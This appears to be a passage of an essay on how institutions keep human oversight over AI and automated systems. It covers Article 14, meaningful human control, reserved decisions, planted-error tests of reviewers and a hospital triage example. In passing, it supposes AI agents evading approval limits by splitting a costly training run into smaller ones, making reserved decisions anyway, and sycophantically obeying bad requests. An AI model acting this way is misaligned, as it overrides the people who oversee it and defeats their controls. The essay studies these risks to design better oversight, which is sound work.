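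Green's evidence shows that legislators should not assume that oversight works, though it does not show that oversight always fails. Article 14 comes close to assuming that it works, because it requires that an overseer be able to reject a wrong output but sets no standard for how many wrong outputs she has to catch.

Oversight rules can also harm the overseer by turning her into a "moral crumple zone," as happened to Uber's test operator. Madeleine Elish gives an older example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light went out when the system signaled a valve to close. The valve stuck open, but the operators thought the dark light meant it was shut, and they cut back the cooling water. They took much of the early blame, although the designers had given them a light that showed the command sent to the valve, not its position. Naming an overseer in law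 gives courts someone to blame, but it doesn't make accidents less likely if nobody checks whether her screen shows what the machine is actually doing.

### Control that answers to reasons

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what kind of control people must have over an autonomous system to be fairly blamed for what it does. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they drew two conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects.

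The definition is meant to address the responsibility gap. It does not require anyone to be at the controls, so railway interlocking can satisfy it while the signaller is away. A machine may fail it even with an operator and a stop button.

Uber's operation of the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe fails both conditions. Everyone at the company presumably wanted its cars to avoid people, but the NTSB found that the designers had not allowed for pedestrians away from a crossing, so the software never classified Herzberg as one. The car therefore did not respond as it should have to the most morally important fact, that a person was in the road. Tracing fails because knowledge and answerability belonged to different people. The engineers who had programmed the one-second delay before hard braking understood the car, but they relied on the operator to handle emergencies. The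 operator knew she had to watch the road, but probably didn't know that the software couldn't recognise a pedestrian away from a crossing.

Testers can check tracking by changing one morally relevant fact at a time, such as moving a dummy pedestrian off the crossing, to see whether the machine responds. To check tracing, they can ask the responsible person to predict what the machine will do in twenty cases she has not seen. If she does no better than a stranger, she does not understand the machine well enough to answer for it. To pass this test, companies would have to restrict many current AI agents to tasks where somebody can predict what they will do.

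The definition leaves open whose reasons are relevant. Uber's one-second delay served the company's wish to avoid false alarms well. A tester can apply the tracking condition only after someone has decided that a pedestrian's life matters more than a smooth ride. That decision is easy, but it is much harder to decide what matters more when a hospital has to choose between patients.

### Decisions on a reserved list

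An institution can also write down the decisions it will not delegate. This guards against the gradual removal of people under competitive pressure, because a published rule is harder for a company to break than a habit. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI testing company Apollo Research suggest that AI companies should disclose which decisions they reserve for people, such as approving a costly training run, releasing a model inside or outside the company, shutting down agents, and weakening the oversight of agents. Companies would also describe every case where an agent made a reserved decision anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions", but has not said which ones.

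They want an American government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write the reporting standard. The proposed standard would require only transparency, so a company that reserved no decisions for people could comply by saying so. That would still be useful for a regulator to know.

An auditor can check whether a company follows its list of reserved decisions by searching its records for any that have no named person beside them. The burden is small if the list is short, because delaying ten decisions a month by a day takes less effort than having people read a million transcripts. A short list is also easier to get around. If people must approve any training run above $10 million, agents could start twenty runs at $9 million each. The list therefore needs limits on totals as well as on single decisions. Even with those limits, the list does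 not stop an agent from discarding alternatives before a person sees the proposal.

One possible way to list what people should not hand over to machines is to ask them what they want to keep. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, collected about a thousand responses on 100 tasks. The most common choice was for a person to lead and AI to assist, and the average response did not favour full automation for any task. But each task had only about ten responses, five to each of two versions of the survey, and people disagreed considerably, particularly about cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner.

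In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person was given nine tasks from nine different areas of life and said how much of each task an AI should do if it could do all of it.

| Area | Average, from 0 (none) to 4 (all) | Would delegate none | Would delegate all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 2.37 | not given here | 25.3% |
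| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | not given here | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Many people said they wanted the AI to do most of the task but leave the last step to them. One wanted an agent to find appointment times and ask for approval before confirming any. But people explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say in only 8.8 percent of the usable answers, so this wish may be less common than the quotations suggest. The sample was also unusually comfortable with AI, since 62 percent had a positive attitude to it.

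Neither survey is a good basis for a list of decisions reserved for people. In both, people's willingness to delegate a task depended mainly on how far they trusted the AI with it. Lubars and Tan found no significant link between willingness to delegate and the task's risk. Wheeler and colleagues, after adjusting for other factors, found none between willingness and the task's effect on other people's well-being. A list based on these preferences would reserve the tasks people enjoy or do not trust a machine to do, and could leave out decisions that are dangerous to delegate. It would be more useful to the makers of personal assistants, whose users mostly bear the results themselves.

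### Ways back

Tomašev and colleagues base the level of supervision partly on whether people can undo the result. An agent that drafts an email needs less supervision than one that sends it. For irreversible tasks, they recommend "liability firebreaks", which stop responsibility from simply passing down a chain of agents. They also recommend a steeper authority gradient, meaning a greater difference in authority between whoever delegates and whoever acts.

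The second recommendation conflicts with a warning in the same paper. The term "authority gradient" comes from aviation, where large differences in rank have kept junior crew from speaking up. Tomašev and colleagues fear that AI agents, which tend to please and obey, may also fail to challenge a bad request. A steeper gradient could then suppress an objection when a mistake would be permanent. Their idea of "dynamic cognitive friction" seems more useful. An agent would question a request, or ask a person to verify it, when the request broke no rule but seemed doubtful in context.

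Being able to work without a machine, rather than only to undo one of its decisions, protects an institution from dependence and from a supplier who changes the product. In May 2021 criminals encrypted much of the computer network of Ireland's public health service, and staff went back to pen and paper. The attackers handed over the decryption key within a week, but the service still needed about four months to restore nearly all of its systems. Practising for a one-day failure is therefore not enough to prepare a hospital for a disruption this long.

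Netflix uses a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down its own servers at random during working hours, so that its engineers have to build a service that survives these failures. An institution that uses AI can run a similar test by switching the AI off for one team at a time and measuring the delays and mistakes. The expensive part is keeping what the test requires, such as records that other software can read, enough trained people, and a contract that lets the institution leave its supplier.

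### Practice by hand

Such a test is only fair to staff who have practised. Robert Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise resuscitation on a dummy every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58 percent of those who practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 26 percent of the three-month group, 21 percent of the six-month group and 15 percent of the annual group. Only 26 people completed the monthly training, about half as many as in each other group, and they may have been the keenest. Still, the annual group did worst, and many institutions offer an annual refresher.

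Institutions that advise people to keep practicing a skill should also track how often they do. The US Federal Aviation Administration had urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but in 2016 the transport department's inspector general found that the agency did not know how often they did so.

Practice on real cases can cause errors if people are worse than the machine. Suppose ten benefits officials each assess one claim a week without the software, or about 500 claims a year in total. If they get 6 percent wrong and the software gets 2 percent wrong, using their decisions instead of the software's would add about 20 errors a year. The office can avoid most of these by showing each official the software's answer after she has made her own decision, and asking a colleague to settle any disagreement. At 20 minutes a claim, this takes about 170 hours a year. It also gives the office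 an independent check on the software, which the office would need anyway to learn whether it should still rely on the software.

### Planted errors and slower approvals

None of these measures shows whether a reviewer notices a mistake. To test that, Pistillo and colleagues propose inserting known flaws into the work of AI agents, such as a code change that secretly lets an intruder in, and counting how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. Testers would also submit flawed proposals for decisions reserved for people and count how many of the proposals were overridden.

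Other industries already use planted cases to test their human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto airport staff's X-ray screens, and American clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the testers know and the laboratory does not. According to Pistillo and colleagues, no AI company has published such a test of its human reviewers. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The gap Apollo describes is real, although Apollo has an interest in demand for such tests because it has run them on both companies' automatic monitors.

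A test needs many planted errors to measure a reviewer's detection rate precisely. If she catches 8 out of 10, her true rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If she catches 80 out of 100, the range is about 71 to 87 percent. Testers also need to include cases without errors and count how many she rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

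Scores on planted errors are probably too high for ordinary work, because people try harder when they suspect a test. Planting errors regularly may also make reviewers better at catching real ones, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images missed 30 percent of the targets when 1 percent of the images contained one, but only 7 percent when half did. Reviewers will still be unprepared for errors that nobody thought to plant.

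Designers can improve a poor score by adding deliberate friction. Lambert observes that human slowness can prevent hasty and dangerous decisions, and friction can restore some of that slowness. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made people wait for an AI's advice, ask for it, or give their own answer first. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice and an explanation immediately, though they tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

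Friction can also make people reject good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded their own reading before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. People also get used to constant friction. In a review of earlier studies, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of computer warnings about drug prescriptions. An office should therefore slow down only the approvals that matter most, and plant errors to check whether the delay helps.

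### Does human authority make decisions worse?

These principles may seem like a lot of effort to protect a worse decision-maker. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people paired with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 of a standard deviation. The losses were mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, as reviewers do. The combination tended to do better when people created something, such as a text, though few of the experiments were of this kind. Neither explanations nor confidence scores reliably helped.

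Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for job applicants. The more often managers overruled the test, the sooner the people they hired left.

Dividing the work better between people and software can help. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) used software to decide whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram. This screening found 29 percent more cancers than the usual two readings without AI, with 44 percent less reading for radiologists and a similar rate of false alarms. The trial did not test the software alone, so its results do not contradict those of Vaccaro and colleagues.

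The objection is right about many decisions about means. If software estimates the risk of cancer better than a radiologist, her corrections will on average make the estimate worse. But a better estimate does not settle which errors matter more. A health service still has to choose how many healthy women it will alarm to find one more cancer. People can therefore hand over most decisions about means and keep those about ends without losing accuracy.

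Setting goals is not fully separate from choosing technical methods. In the trial with the farming cooperative, choices of method that looked technical largely determined the recommendation. Whoever sets the goals needs to see how each technical option would affect people, for example how many more women the service would call back.

People who handle individual cases should also keep a limited power to decide how goals are pursued. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema every week. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. An institution can let a reviewer overrule the machine when she can name a fact it was not given, and then check how often those exceptions are right. The managers studied by Hoffman and colleagues probably made too many exceptions.

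### A hospital triage system

Suppose an emergency department sees 50,000 patients a year and buys a program that suggests how urgently each one needs a doctor. The department has good reason to want help. Dana Sax and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million visits to Californian emergency departments and judged that staff had misjudged the urgency of about a third of patients. Staff had ranked most of these patients as too urgent, but they had ranked 3.3 percent of all patients as not urgent enough.

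| Principle | What the department does | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that people can refuse | The nurse ranks each patient before she sees the program's suggestion | Managers question her only when she disagrees with it |
| Meaningful human control | A named doctor answers for the program | She cannot predict its suggestions for twenty new patients |
| Reserved decisions | Senior doctors set the thresholds and decide who gets the last intensive care bed | Someone finds a changed threshold that no doctor approved |
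| Working without the machine | Staff use paper for a full shift several times a year | Urgent patients wait much longer on those shifts |
| Practice by hand | New nurses work without the program at first | They rank patients less well than earlier recruits did |
| Planted errors and friction | Nurses rank recorded cases, some with wrong suggestions, and two nurses must agree to lower a real patient's priority | They follow most of the wrong suggestions |

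Ranking patients herself gives the nurse daily practice, and recording her rankings shows the department where she and the program differ. If each recording takes 30 seconds, the department spends about 420 hours a year on it. When the two rankings disagree, the patient keeps the more urgent one until someone has reviewed the case. The planted errors must stay in recorded cases, because a deliberately wrong suggestion could harm a real patient.

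Tracking is the condition that a triage program could most easily fail without anyone noticing. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients did die less often, but that was because hospitals treated them as emergencies and often sent them straight to intensive care. A program that used this pattern to decide who could wait would have withheld the care that kept them alive. The department should test the program on such patients, and the doctor who answers for it should know why it may misjudge their risk.

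Setting the thresholds requires a judgment about ends. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 patients need a doctor immediately and the program misses 80 of them. If the nurses recognise half of those, 40 patients get care sooner. But if the nurses also mistakenly rank 3 percent of the other 49,000 as immediate, another 1,470 patients a year, or about four a day, go to the front of the queue and delay everyone behind them. The program can estimate the length of those delays, but senior doctors have to decide whether earlier care for the 40 justifies them, and they should be able to defend that decision to a patient who waited.

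The arrangement is most likely to break down on a winter night with two nurses off sick. A nurse with a full waiting room will be tempted to look at the machine's suggestion first, and she may not find a colleague to confirm a lower priority. If the department tests its reviewers only on quiet afternoons, it will not know whether the nurses or the machine are making the decisions on those nights.
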